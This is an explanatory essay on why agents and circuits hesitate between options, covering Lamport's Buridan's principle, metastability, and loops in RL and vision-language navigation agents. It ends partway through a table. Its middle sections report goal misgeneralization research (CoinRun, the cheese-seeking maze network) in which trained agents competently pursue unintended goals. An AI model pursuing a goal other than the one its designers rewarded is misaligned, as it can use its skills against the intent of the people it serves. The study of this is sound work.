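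Robots that choose among subgoals can behave similarly. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on a robot-control framework called AICON, describes a rule by which the robot follows whichever path has the steepest gradient. When two paths are nearly equally steep, measurement noise can make the robot switch between them at successive time steps and make little progress on either. Mengers and Brock, whose experiments the tutorial cites, smoothed the control signal and let the robot switch only when another path was better by a margin. On a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, its success rate stayed between 94% and 100% across a range of settings.

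Noise can also help, according to the tutorial. In a fully deterministic setting, the robot can stay stuck in a repeating cycle even with these measures, and a small amount of noise breaks the cycle.

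## Can any agent be guaranteed to choose in time?

On a grid, an agent with exact values is guaranteed to choose in time, because it reaches an end of the corridor within ten steps from every square. A physical agent cannot have this guarantee if it must pick one of several separate options by a deadline and its behavior depends continuously on something like its position. Some starting positions will leave it undecided when the time runs out. Engineers can make those positions so rare that they hardly ever matter, and every modern computer relies on this.

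Lamport wrote up the argument in 1984 as *Buridan's Principle* and sent it to *Science*, which rejected it. In an online note, he recalls that one reviewer found the paper "of major philosophical importance" and another thought it might be "an elaborate joke". A physics journal published it 28 years later.

### The argument

Lamport (2012), in *Buridan’s Principle*, puts one bale of hay at position 0 and the other at position 1. If the donkey starts at x, its position at time t is A_t(x). The argument has four steps:

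1. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1 at every time t.
2. The donkey is a physical system, so a tiny change in where it starts makes only a tiny change in where it is at time t. In other words, A_t(x) is a continuous function of x.
3. A continuous function that is 0 at one end and 1 at the other takes every value in between. Some starting points therefore leave the donkey between the bales at time t.
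4. These starting points form a range with some width, because the neighbors of a donkey that is halfway at time t are also near halfway.

The time t can be as long as anyone likes, including long enough for the donkey to starve.

Lamport's principle rules out a bounded decision time, meaning a single deadline that every donkey meets. Most donkeys may still choose at once, and even the slow ones may choose eventually.

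### The crossing and the tree

Lamport's first modern example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing without a gate and then drives on when it seems safe. The train reaches the crossing at time 0. A driver who arrives long before then is already across, and one who arrives afterwards waits on the near side. If the car's position at time 0 depends continuously on when it arrived, some arrival times put it in the middle of the track. The driver would probably experience this as hesitation, and would start to cross and then switch between brake and accelerator. Adding a gate makes a collision less likely but cannot rule it out, since the gate might come down on the roof of a hesitating car and slow it further.

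In the second example, a car is heading for a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver keeps up speed, the car hits the tree from some starting positions. If the driver can brake, the car can slow down more the closer its path comes to the tree, and stop in front of it. The driver might then sit there for a long time, but would never crash.

Stopping solves the problem at the tree but not at the crossing. If cars start side by side, one at every position across the road, their positions a few seconds later form an unbroken curve. The ends of the curve have passed the tree on the left and right, but the cars in the middle can stop before reaching it, so the curve bends around the near side of the trunk. At the crossing, the cars can move in only one dimension and the track lies between the two outcomes, so the curve has to cross the track.

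For the same reason, Zou and colleagues include a time limit in their proof that continuous policies must fail around an obstacle. Without the limit, a continuous policy could keep every car safe by letting some stop before the obstacle and never arrive.

An airplane heading for a balloon cannot stop, but it can pass above, below or at any angle, so its pilot has no discrete choice to make. Lamport shows that some starting positions still lead to a collision. His argument starts with a large rectangle of starting positions, where planes on the left edge pass left of the balloon, planes on the top edge pass above it, and so on. When these planes draw level with the balloon, their positions form a loop around it. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, the loop does too, so it must cross the balloon on the way, and a plane starting from the corresponding position hits the balloon.

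Lamport considers two ways to avoid the problem. One is to decide in advance, for example always to pass on the right, but nobody would follow that rule if the tree were at the far right of the road. The other is to drop the requirement that the choice be discrete, as when someone torn between chocolate and vanilla ice cream has half of each. The driver can't do this, because a path halfway between left and right leads into the tree.

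### The same problem inside a computer

An arbiter is a circuit that makes a discrete decision based on a continuous input. Computers need one to respond to outside events that can happen at any moment. In Lamport's example, a device sets a flag when it needs attention, and the computer checks the flag at every instruction. Occasionally the computer checks while the flag is changing. If 0 volts represents 0 and 5 volts represents 1, the circuit may then output 2.5 volts, which some parts of the computer treat as 0 and others as 1.

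Either answer would have been fine, since the device can wait for one more instruction, but having no clear answer can cause damage. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) describes a spacecraft whose power supply burned out in the lab after it had passed a year of testing. Two circuits had read the same changing signal, and one could settle on 1 while the other settled on 0. This put the control logic in an inconsistent state, which made it switch on too many units at once.

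Engineers call the undecided state metastability and often compare it to a ball resting on a mountain peak. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen, 2016) cites Marino's 1981 result that no digital circuit can avoid, resolve or even detect metastability with certainty. The standard remedy is to wait before using the circuit's output.

### Why waiting helps

Near an unstable balance, the push away from the balance point is roughly proportional to the distance from it. If x is that distance and τ is a time that depends on the system,

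dx/dt = x/τ, which gives x(t) = x₀ × e^(t/τ),

where x₀ is the starting distance. Suppose the decision counts as made once the system is a distance X from balance, on either side. That takes a time of

τ × ln(X/|x₀|).

This decision time is finite for every start except perfect balance, but it has no upper limit because x₀ can be arbitrarily small. It grows slowly as x₀ shrinks, with a start ten times closer to balance adding only 2.3τ.

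The system is still undecided at time t if it started closer to balance than X × e^(−t/τ). If all starts between −X and X are equally likely, the chance of this is

e^(−t/τ).

| Waiting time | Chance of still being undecided |
|---|---|
| τ | 37% |
| 5τ | 0.7% |
| 10τ | 0.0045%, or 1 in 22,000 |
| 20τ | 1 in 490 million |
| 35τ | 1 in 1.6 × 10^15 |

Ginosar derives the same law for a latch, the part of a circuit that stores one bit. Two amplifiers drive each other in a loop, and the voltage difference between them grows in proportion to e^(t/τ). In his example, τ is about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The clock ticks a billion times a second and the input changes 100 million times a second, so the latch becomes metastable about two million times a second. Even so, with a wait of one clock cycle, or 100τ, the average time between failures is 4 × 10^29 years.

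The same exponential makes failures frequent when τ is large. In a second example, low voltage and high temperature raise τ to 100 picoseconds, so one tick is only 10τ. The circuit then fails every minute or two, even though the input now changes just a thousand times a second. Waiting three ticks instead of one raises the time between failures to about 1,000 years. According to Kinniment (2009), a designer needs to allow a wait of about 35τ to get a century between failures.

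These odds assume that nothing steers the system towards balance. Kinniment warns that inputs can be "malicious" and cause metastability every time. Lamport notes that a test circuit built to find the points of indecision can make an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. The alternating sensor errors that hold an agent between two routes are a similar case.

### Defaults, discrete states, noise and electrons

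A default action does not solve the problem, although people usually suggest one when they first hear the principle. If the driver's rule is to stop when they cannot decide whether it is safe to cross, they must still decide whether they are undecided, and that is another discrete decision based on the same continuous input. *Architectural Design of a RAM Arbiter* (2014) describes circuit designers making this mistake by adding a part that detects the hung state and pushes the arbiter one way. The paper compares this to training the donkey to go left whenever it notices a hard choice, but the donkey can still get stuck deciding whether a choice is hard.

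Lamport read a similar idea in a newspaper article, which proposed settling very close elections by tossing a coin. Lawyers would then argue about whether the result was close enough for a toss. But a tie-breaking rule works in software, because two stored numbers are either equal or not.

Another objection is that a latch always ends up at 0 or 1, so continuity cannot apply to it. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017; first written in 1976) answers this by looking at the whole output over time instead of the final state. Suppose a circuit outputs either a positive pulse or a negative one. As its input moves towards the balance point, the positive pulse comes later and later. At the balance point it never comes, and on the other side a negative pulse appears, very late at first and then earlier. Over any fixed stretch of time, the output changes continuously with the input,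 even though the final state jumps. If the circuit always had to produce a pulse by a fixed time, the output could not change continuously from one pulse to the other.

Noise is a more tempting escape, since nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge for long. Lamport's reply is that random vibrations are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to make it fall. The balance equation shows why. If small random pushes act on the system all the time, then after a few multiples of τ its position is

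x(t) = (x₀ + N) × e^(t/τ),

where N is a weighted sum of the pushes, with the earliest counting most. So the noise has the same effect as moving the starting point by a random amount.

The noise helps a great deal if the donkey starts exactly at the balance point. With a typical N of 1% of X, its chance of still being undecided after 10τ falls from 100% to about 0.4%. But if the donkey starts at a random point, the noise moves it onto the balance point as often as off it, and the chance stays at 0.0045%. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) uses the first effect, adding noise to move a system away from the standstill points that obstacles create. Noise can make arrival practically certain in the long run, but it doesn't guarantee arrival by any particular time.

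The last possible exception comes from quantum mechanics, where some measurements appear to have only two possible results, such as an electron's spin being up or down. Lamport imagines an arbiter in which the flag controls a magnet that sets an electron's spin. A second magnet then deflects the electron towards an upper or a lower detector. If the flag is changing when the first magnet sets the spin, nobody can predict which detector the electron will hit, but it seems that it must hit one of them.

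The electron may hit neither detector. To get an answer by a deadline, the experimenter has to confine the electron to a limited region when it enters the device. By the uncertainty principle, its speed then has no upper limit, so it may pass the second magnet too fast to be deflected much and fly between the detectors. Lamport admits that he has no general argument, only an analysis of this one device. In the 2012 revision he adds that a later, more careful analysis of the apparatus reached the same conclusion.

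### How much the argument proves

No experiment can show that a physical system is continuous, because continuity concerns arbitrarily small differences and every instrument has limited precision. An experiment also cannot show that a decision time is unbounded, because an arbiter that fails to decide within a week might still always decide within a year. Lamport compares the principle to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. No measurement can prove that an orbit is exactly an ellipse, but the law predicts measurements very well. Similarly, we can conclude from the principle that a decision will occasionally take far longer than usual.

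Continuity follows from known theorems when ordinary differential equations describe the system, as they do for a simple circuit or a moving point. But Lamport knew of no equally general result for partial differential equations, which describe things like heat flow and fluids.

The argument also doesn't establish how often long decisions happen. Donkeys don't starve between bales of hay, because the range of starting points that would lead to starvation is too narrow to hit, even on purpose. A driver at a railway crossing has only a few seconds to decide, so the range there should be wider, but Lamport calls it an open question whether such indecision has ever caused a real accident. Investigators who have never heard of it are unlikely to identify it as a cause.

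The argument also covers people, who must make discrete choices in limited time, as long as their actions depend continuously on what they perceive. Before the next sentence begins, for example, a listener may have to decide which of two similar words a speaker used. Lamport mentions two psychological models in which the time to choose grows without limit as two options become harder to tell apart. The researchers who fitted curves to the data drew them as if this time had a limit.

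If nobody can be sure of deciding in time, this could affect who deserves blame. A lifeguard might see two swimmers in trouble, equally far away in opposite directions, and hesitate until it is too late to save either. If the hesitation was of the kind Lamport describes, no amount of training could have ruled it out completely. That might excuse a failure to act, though it would not obviously excuse a harmful action. But such hesitation would almost never be the most likely explanation, because training can make it extremely rare, while carelessness is common.

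### Policies that only see a grid

The principle applies only to a continuous range of inputs, but the corridor has 20 squares. There is no position between a and b where the agent could get stuck, so a guarantee is possible. The agent can still loop forever if its value estimates are wrong, but that failure is unrelated to Lamport's argument.

*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) reports that Anderson and Gouda extended the result to purely digital systems, proving that indecision can last arbitrarily long even without a continuum. This cannot be true of every digital system, because the corridor agent is digital and always arrives in time when its values are exact.

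A language model also chooses from a finite list based on finite text, so the principle does not explain why reasoning models repeat themselves. A server running such a model does have one continuous input, the time each request arrives. Its hardware has to register every request as arriving before or after a clock tick, and it relies on the same waiting trick as any other computer.

### Policies with a smooth output

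The principle applies most directly to an agent that moves through continuous space and outputs a continuous action, like the PPO agent on the circle when it takes the average of its action distribution. Giving the agent a clock does not help, because if each step depends continuously on the one before, the result of a thousand steps still depends continuously on the starting point. Such an agent has a standstill point between the two routes, and the exponential law gives an estimate of how much that matters.

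Near the standstill point, the agent's speed is roughly proportional to its distance from that point, so an agent with a steeper policy chooses faster. If the agent on the circle reaches its full speed of 1 radian per second at a distance of 0.1 radians, τ is 0.1 seconds. Only 0.0045% of starts within 0.1 radians of the standstill point then leave the agent still that close after one second. If it reaches full speed only at 0.5 radians, τ is 0.5 seconds and the corresponding figure is 14%.

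The same law helps explain why the dangerous starting positions that Zou and colleagues found lay in a strip less than a centimeter wide. Suppose a car has to be a meter to one side of the center line when it reaches an obstacle three seconds ahead, and τ is 0.5 seconds. It fails if it starts within e^(−6) meters of the line, a strip about half a centimeter wide. With six seconds of warning, the strip would be about a hundredth of a millimeter wide, so seeing the obstacle earlier has the same effect as waiting for an agent that cannot stop.

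A designer can also build in a short τ. *From Vision to Decision* (2026) describes a robot controller in which the neutral state becomes unstable once a parameter μ passes a threshold μ*. The controller then settles on one of two symmetrical options, as if it had flipped a coin. Close to the neutral state, x changes at a rate proportional to (μ − μ*) × x. So τ is proportional to 1/(μ − μ*), and the decision gets faster as μ moves further past μ*.

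### Policies that draw an action at random

Many recent robot policies start from random noise and turn it into a planned movement, so the same situation can lead to a left turn one time and a right turn the next. Lamport and Palais's reply to the noise objection, which treats noise as one more unpredictable input, fits these policies closely because noise is an actual input to them.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) tests what happens between two noise inputs that lead to different routes. It keeps the situation fixed, feeds the network 101 evenly spaced blends of the two inputs, and measures how steeply the planned movement changes across the blends. If the network is continuous, it cannot jump from one route to the other, so some blends must produce a movement in between.

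How often a random draw lands there depends on the steepness. If the two sets of good movements are a distance Δ apart and the output changes by at most L per unit of noise, the strip between them is at least Δ/L wide. If Δ is 1 meter and L is 100 meters per unit, the strip is at least 0.01 units wide. *STEP* (2026) calculated a finite upper limit on the steepness of a trained diffusion policy, a common network of this type. The limit was large, so the strip could be very narrow.

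### Greedy choice between separate actions

An argmax jumps from "left" to "right" with nothing in between, so the second step of Lamport's argument fails for it. A greedy agent on the circle can therefore meet a fixed deadline from every starting point in a simulation with exact readings. MUPO, the method Zou and colleagues use to make steering jump between candidate actions, relies on the same discontinuity.

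Lamport would answer that no physical machine computes this jump exactly. The processor that runs the argmax can meet its deadline because it works with stored bits, whose voltages lie in one of two separate ranges. But before the network runs, an analog-to-digital converter has to turn the sensor's continuous signal into bits, and that conversion involves the decision that can't be guaranteed to finish in time.

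The risk at that stage is extremely small. With the values from Ginosar's first example, the chance that a changing input leaves a latch undecided after one clock tick is below 10^(−45). If a converter is even roughly as reliable, the greedy policy has replaced a strip of road a few millimeters wide with one far too narrow to hit. The real robot's success with MUPO is therefore consistent with Lamport's principle.

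Friedrichs and colleagues show that a circuit can also limit the effect of an uncertain bit without waiting for it to settle. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a converter caught between them could leave all four bits uncertain and produce almost any number. In Gray code, where neighboring numbers differ by a single bit, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100. Only the first bit can then be uncertain, and the reading is 7 or 8 whichever way it settles. Their circuits carry this uncertain bit through the calculation and turn it back into a small uncertainty in a continuous output. This works well for adjusting the speed of a clock, but it would not help a car that has to choose a side, because that choice is not continuous.

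A reliable converter and an argmax that finishes on time guarantee that an agent acts at every step, but not that it reaches its goal. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) compares a simple rule with a learned policy for choosing among the same candidate directions for a robot. At every step, the rule picks the candidate closest to the goal, regardless of its previous choice. In one comparison, both methods covered about the same distance, just under 6 meters, but the rule took 143 steps and the learned policy took 98. The rule switched between candidates 55 times, against 10 for the learned policy, and made 19 large turns instead of 5. In one case, the turning back and forth made the robot hit an obstacle.

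The rule always produced a direction on time, so better circuits would not have helped this robot. Its best choice kept changing because the candidates moved as the robot moved. The paper gives the rule's lack of memory as one likely reason for the difference, but the rule also only pointed the robot at a candidate, so memory may not explain all of it.

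## Does going back and forth show a wrong goal or a missing skill?

An agent that goes back and forth between two targets without reaching either may have two goals that alternately control its behavior. It may have lost the ability to navigate. Or it may rate both targets about correctly, but small errors in the ratings decide each choice and it doesn't remember the previous one. All three can produce the same track, so going back and forth does not by itself show a wrong goal or a missing skill.

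How to fix the behavior depends on its cause. An agent with a wrong goal needs training that no longer rewards that goal, and an agent with a missing skill needs more practice. If the agent's only fault is that it doesn't stick to a choice, neither is the obvious fix.

### Goals and capabilities

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways an agent can fail in situations unlike its training. In capability misgeneralization, it no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it acts as competently as before but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

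Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, which only causes accidents, because the agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

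They also give a formal test, which compares how likely a path is under two assumptions. The first is that the path came from an agent pursuing some goal, and the second is that it came from a "device", a simple fixed rule with no goal. The probabilities are averaged over many possible goals and many possible rules, respectively. If an agent earns little reward but its paths are more likely under the first assumption, it counts as goal misgeneralization.

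Langosco and colleagues tried the test on constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave paths that led straight to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.

An agent that goes back and forth between two targets and reaches neither doesn't fit well as a case of either a wrong goal or a missing skill. It never arrives anywhere, so it isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal, but it can find its way around walls and each step takes it towards one of the targets, so it isn't helpless. In the CoinRun results, an agent that got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end of the level counted as a capability failure, whatever the cause. The formal test could give the opposite answer, because it treats every accessible square as a possible goal. If an agent hovers around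 a square between two targets, the test might classify that square as its goal.

### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

The best-studied agent with two competing targets is a simulated mouse in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of networks to guide it to a piece of cheese, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed the inner workings of one of them in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. While that network was being trained, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze, but in the tests it could be anywhere.

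The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and gives probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and doing nothing. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the run.

When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, shows a maze in which the mouse gets within three squares of the cheese but still heads for the corner.

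To find out what determines the choice, Mini and colleagues looked at decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner part. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They then discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in its training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns measurements into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time using three distances:

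- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that which one it pursues depends on the situation. If the choice were random, measurements of the maze would not help predict it.

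The third distance is the most surprising, because an agent that simply discounted later rewards would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not its straight-line distance through the walls. But the evidence for this effect is weak. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, report that leaving this distance out made no difference to accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy in the first batch fell to 75.9%.

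Grietzer and Turner also describe a rival explanation with a single, fixed set of values. In this explanation, the mouse gains a little value at every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for being on the cheese, but has not learned that the cheese ends the run. It would also be more willing to fetch cheese near the corner. They doubted that a detailed comparison with the mouse's behavior would support this explanation, but they had not made one.

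Experiments on the network's internal values favor the idea that it has several goals. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that track where the cheese is. Raising one of 32,768 values often sent the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze. They also recorded how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity. When they subtracted that difference during a run, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Adding a similar "top-right" difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and making both changes produced both effects. The cheese and the corner therefore seem to influence the mouse through partly separate parts of the network.

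In one of these experiments, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in the eleven channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the preferred action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the preferred action should have stayed the same, but it still changed in 11%. The researchers infer that the channels also carry other information. At some of these decision squares, the top actions may also have been so nearly tied that a slight disturbance changed which one the agent preferred.

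### Runs that reach neither target

Nobody appears to have counted how often this mouse goes back and forth. Mini and colleagues mention in a footnote that it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner in some mazes, but they do not say how many. Their regression can't show this either, because it only separates runs that reached the cheese from runs that didn't, and so groups a mouse that wavered until time ran out with one that walked straight to the corner.

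According to a later analysis of the same network, which also gives no figure, the mouse very rarely gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, "except for occasionally getting stuck in a corner", but they don't report how often it got stuck.

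One person who answered the team's questions about how the network would generalize had expected much more trouble. They predicted that the mouse would go to the top-right region, head for the cheese, turn back once it had left the region, and finally stop between the two. They also expected it to loop at T-junctions where neither branch was clearly better.

The three distances suggest why such standstills might be rare. If the cheese attracts the mouse more strongly at close range, each step towards it makes the next one more likely. A standstill requires an attraction that weakens as the mouse approaches.

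That could still happen in mazes where the path to the cheese begins by leading away from it. The first steps then reduce the number of steps left but increase the straight-line distance, and if the increase in distance affects the mouse more, it turns back. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the mouse's priorities do change with its position. They point out that data from decision squares cannot settle this, because the data cover only one moment in each maze.

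The team's arrow maps could settle whether going back and forth shows a wrong goal or a missing skill. Because the network has no memory, researchers can put the mouse on every open square and see what it would do there. They then draw an arrow on each square. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. Two neighboring squares whose arrows point at each other form the same kind of loop as squares a and b in the corridor.

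Loops would be easy to count in these mazes because there are no circular routes, so exactly one path connects any two squares. To return to a square it has left, the mouse must turn round somewhere. If it always takes its most likely action, it will then repeat its earlier move from the square it steps back onto and go forward again. Such a mouse, if it never reaches the cheese, must therefore end up either standing still or going back and forth between two adjacent squares.

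Only the cheese ends a run, so a mouse that has walked to the corner must also stand still or move back and forth there until time runs out. A mouse that does this in the corner has reached the wrong goal, whereas one that does it halfway between the cheese and the corner has failed to choose. An arrow of zero length may mean either that left and right are equally likely or that the mouse prefers to do nothing.

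In the recorded runs, the mouse chose each action at random, weighted by the network's probabilities. This randomness would eventually get it out of most loops, so the network may contain more loops than appear in the runs.

### Agents guided by vision-language models

Researchers have described loops more directly in agents that use a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Habibpour and Afghah (2025), in *History-Augmented Vision-Language Models for Frontier-Based Zero-Shot Object Navigation*, built a simulated robot that searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a couch. At each step, the model looks at the current view and scores four moves (forward, backward, left and right) by how likely each is to lead to the object. The system adds these scores to a map and heads for the most promising edge of the explored area.

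In the loop that Habibpour and Afghah illustrate, the model first recommends that the robot turn back. After the robot moves, a different point scores higher from the new view, and the robot changes direction again. They attribute this to ambiguous scenes, such as two identical doorways, in which the options would be nearly tied. But they do not give the scores from the loop, and they report another fault that can occur without a tie. The model sometimes recommended turning away from a room it had just identified as likely to contain the object.

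Their remedy is to list the robot's last ten actions in the prompt and tell the model to avoid repetitive ones. The robot found the object in 23 of 50 episodes (46%) with this history and 22 of 50 (44%) without it. The difference is one episode, though they call the drop substantial and the history crucial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points, they would have needed nearly 10,000 episodes for each version. The history may have prevented some loops without changing the success rate, but they did not count loops.

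Wang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *ScoutNav*, did count them. Their agent follows written directions through simulated buildings. To save money, a small local model gathers information, such as distances and earlier views, and a stronger model then chooses the move. They define a reversal as a move that changes the agent's heading by at least 135 degrees, and an oscillation as two reversals in a row. They tested four versions with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the stronger model, each on the same 100 episodes:

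| Version | Success | Average path | Oscillations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model does everything | 77% | 15.8 m | 0.37 |
| ScoutNav | 79% | 19.8 m | 0.93 |
| ScoutNav with earlier views supplied | 76% | 16.6 m | 0.36 |
| ScoutNav with a second reversal needing confirmation | 74% | 18.8 m | 0.47 |

Dividing the work more than doubled the agent's oscillations and made its path a quarter longer, but it reached its destination about as often. The success rate alone would not have revealed these changes.

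Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger model lacked visual context rather than deliberation. Neither a wrong goal nor a tie caused its oscillations. The model could ask for more information three times, and then it had to move. These forced moves made up 71% of its moves, and 31% of them were reversals, compared with 12% of its voluntary moves. Supplying the view from the start and the previous view ahead brought oscillations back to their original level, but this version also allowed a fourth request, so the added views may not explain the whole improvement. Asking the model to confirm a second reversal also removed about half of the oscillations, but the paths stayed long.

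Several other papers from 2026 describe individual failures. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), an agent had to put a dog figurine on a desk with a black handle. It picked up the figurine, then went back and forth between two desks, making eight trips in a row before it ran out of steps. The agent kept a short summary of its past instead of a full record, and the summary left out that it had already visited both desks. Its goal was right, but it had lost the information it needed to rule out a desk.

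*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) sorts navigation failures into perception, memory, planning and decision. In its example of a memory failure, an agent was told to walk to another bedroom. It got there, but lost track of having started in a bedroom and left again.

A short memory does not always prevent looping. *PRISM* (2026) describes agents that circled through two or three rooms until they ran out of their 60 steps, although they could recall their last ten steps. A circuit longer than ten steps would not fit in that memory. The agents also always took the model's top-scored output, so random sampling could not break the loop.

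These are selected examples rather than rates, and strong agents can also fail in the opposite way, by committing too soon. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) examines all 18 failures in one test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In every failure, the agent decided to stop before it had used up its 500 actions. It turned back in only three, too late to help. In 14, the right alternative had been in view. The agent typically settled on the first or most noticeable thing that matched its instructions, so more commitment would have made it perform worse. In one episode, it mistook the first glass display case for the "glass info panes" it was looking for and stopped there with 444 actions left.

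### Which explanation fits?

The best-supported explanation of which target the mouse reaches is that it has several context-dependent goals. This explains going back and forth only if the balance between those goals shifts as the mouse moves, which nobody has shown.

Lost competence is a poor explanation for the mouse's behavior, since the mouse finds its way through thousands of new mazes. It is a much better explanation for the agent with the two desks, if competence includes keeping track of what it has already done. An agent in an unfamiliar maze may also lack information it needs, even when it can see everything.

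The mouse plausibly has a sound preference but doesn't commit to a choice, though this is untested. Langosco and colleagues trained their networks with a discount factor of 0.999, at which a wrong step followed by a correction reduces the reward by only 0.2%, so training barely penalized an occasional step backwards. The mouse also has no memory of its last move.

This third explanation differs from lost competence only in degree. In both cases the agent's scores contain errors, and what separates them is the size of the errors compared with the action gap. Some experiments can measure that, and others can reveal a shift between goals:

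| Change | Goals that take turns | Lost competence | Near-tie without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one target | Agent goes to the other | Agent still fails | Agent goes to the other |
| Move one target much closer | Agent may still turn back | Little change | Loop disappears |
| Add a record of recent moves | Agent may still alternate | Helps if the missing skill was remembering | Agent can learn to keep going |
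| Draw actions at random instead of taking the top one | Runs may end at either target | Agent wanders for a long time | Agent soon reaches one target |

**Removing a target.** Suppose we remove the reward at the right end of the corridor. On square a, stepping left is still worth 0.904, but stepping right is now worth 0.886 because the agent would have to come back, so the gap doubles from 0.009 to 0.018. An agent whose estimates are off by 0.006 can loop when there are two targets but not when there is one. If its estimates are off by 0.01, it can loop in both cases. A loop that continues after a target is removed therefore suggests larger errors, provided that removing the target doesn't change the errors.

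Researchers can remove the cheese from the mouse's maze, but they can only weaken a corner's influence, by changing the maze or the network. Changing the network is less reliable, because subtracting the "top-right" difference did not make the mouse less likely to go to that corner.

If an agent loops because two targets are nearly tied, moving one target should move the loop. If the right end of the corridor moves two squares closer, the two middle squares shift one square to the left, and the loop should shift with them. A loop caused by a fault in one place would stay where it was. If the agent keeps turning back even when one target is far closer than the other, a near-tie cannot be the reason.

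In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, put the cheese in 122 different positions, and colored each position on a map by the reward the mouse earned when the cheese was there. A similar map could mark the cheese positions for which the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. If these formed a thin band between the positions where it chose the cheese and those where it chose the corner, near-ties would be the likely cause. Failures scattered all over the maze would suggest lost competence.

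Adding memory is a hard test to interpret. A full record of past observations helps an agent both stick to its choice and keep track of where it has already searched, so an improvement could have either cause. Adding only the last move would be a cleaner test, but the network would need retraining to use it, and that could also change its errors.

A memory can also fail because it has the wrong form. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) swapped memory systems in an agent that runs a simulated delivery business. With one method of reasoning, a more structured memory raised the average hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67. With another, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. So an agent that keeps looping after researchers give it a memory may still have a memory problem.

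Adding randomness to an agent's choices can distinguish a small local error from a widespread one. Suppose a corridor agent's errors are just large enough to trap it between a and b under greedy choice, but its scores are correct everywhere else. With softmax choice at a temperature of 0.01, it would reach an end in about 14 steps on average, four more than necessary. At the same temperature, the agent whose scores favored the middle on every square needed 2.3 million steps.

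Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once per maze, so their data do not show whether it would make the same choice again in the same maze. Repeated runs from the same starting point would show this. If the mouse went to the cheese in half of 100 repeats and to the corner in the other half, that maze would be a good place to look for near-ties.

### What to record

Abdel Sadek and colleagues score each run twice, once for the intended goal and once for the likely wrong one. An agent that has learned the wrong goal scores low on the first and high on the second. An agent that goes back and forth scores low on both, and so does one that is lost. In a maze without circular routes, the share of steps spent on the path between the two targets could distinguish these last two. The back-and-forth agent stays mostly on that path, while the lost one also wanders into dead ends.

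Near-ties between actions are better measured from the action probabilities than from the critic's values. The critic is a second network that PPO trains to estimate the value of each state, and its estimates don't always match what the acting network does. Langosco and colleagues showed this by making the wall at the end of CoinRun levels passable. The critic gave the highest value to the position just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic can therefore give two states equal values even when the agent consistently chooses one over the other.

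If the tests point to a wrong goal, more varied training can help. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, mice trained in the ordinary way went to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. With training methods that look for mazes where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible policy's, only 1% of the mazes had to be like this. If the agent is instead looping between nearly equal options, such training would help only to the extent that it also made the agent's errors smaller.

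## What makes an agent commit to one option?

An agent commits when its last choice affects its next one. It might store the choice and switch only when another option is clearly better, decide less often, or plan several moves at once. Memory alone is not enough. Habibpour and Afghah listed a robot's last ten actions in its prompt, but the model could still ignore them.

Commitment works because whole routes are easier to tell apart than single steps. In the corridor, the gap between the next two steps never exceeds 0.02, because the value of a wrong step assumes that the agent turns back immediately. The difference between going left for good and going right for good grows much larger:

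| Agent's position | Gap between next steps | Gap between whole routes |
|---|---|---|
| Square a | 0.009 | 0.009 |
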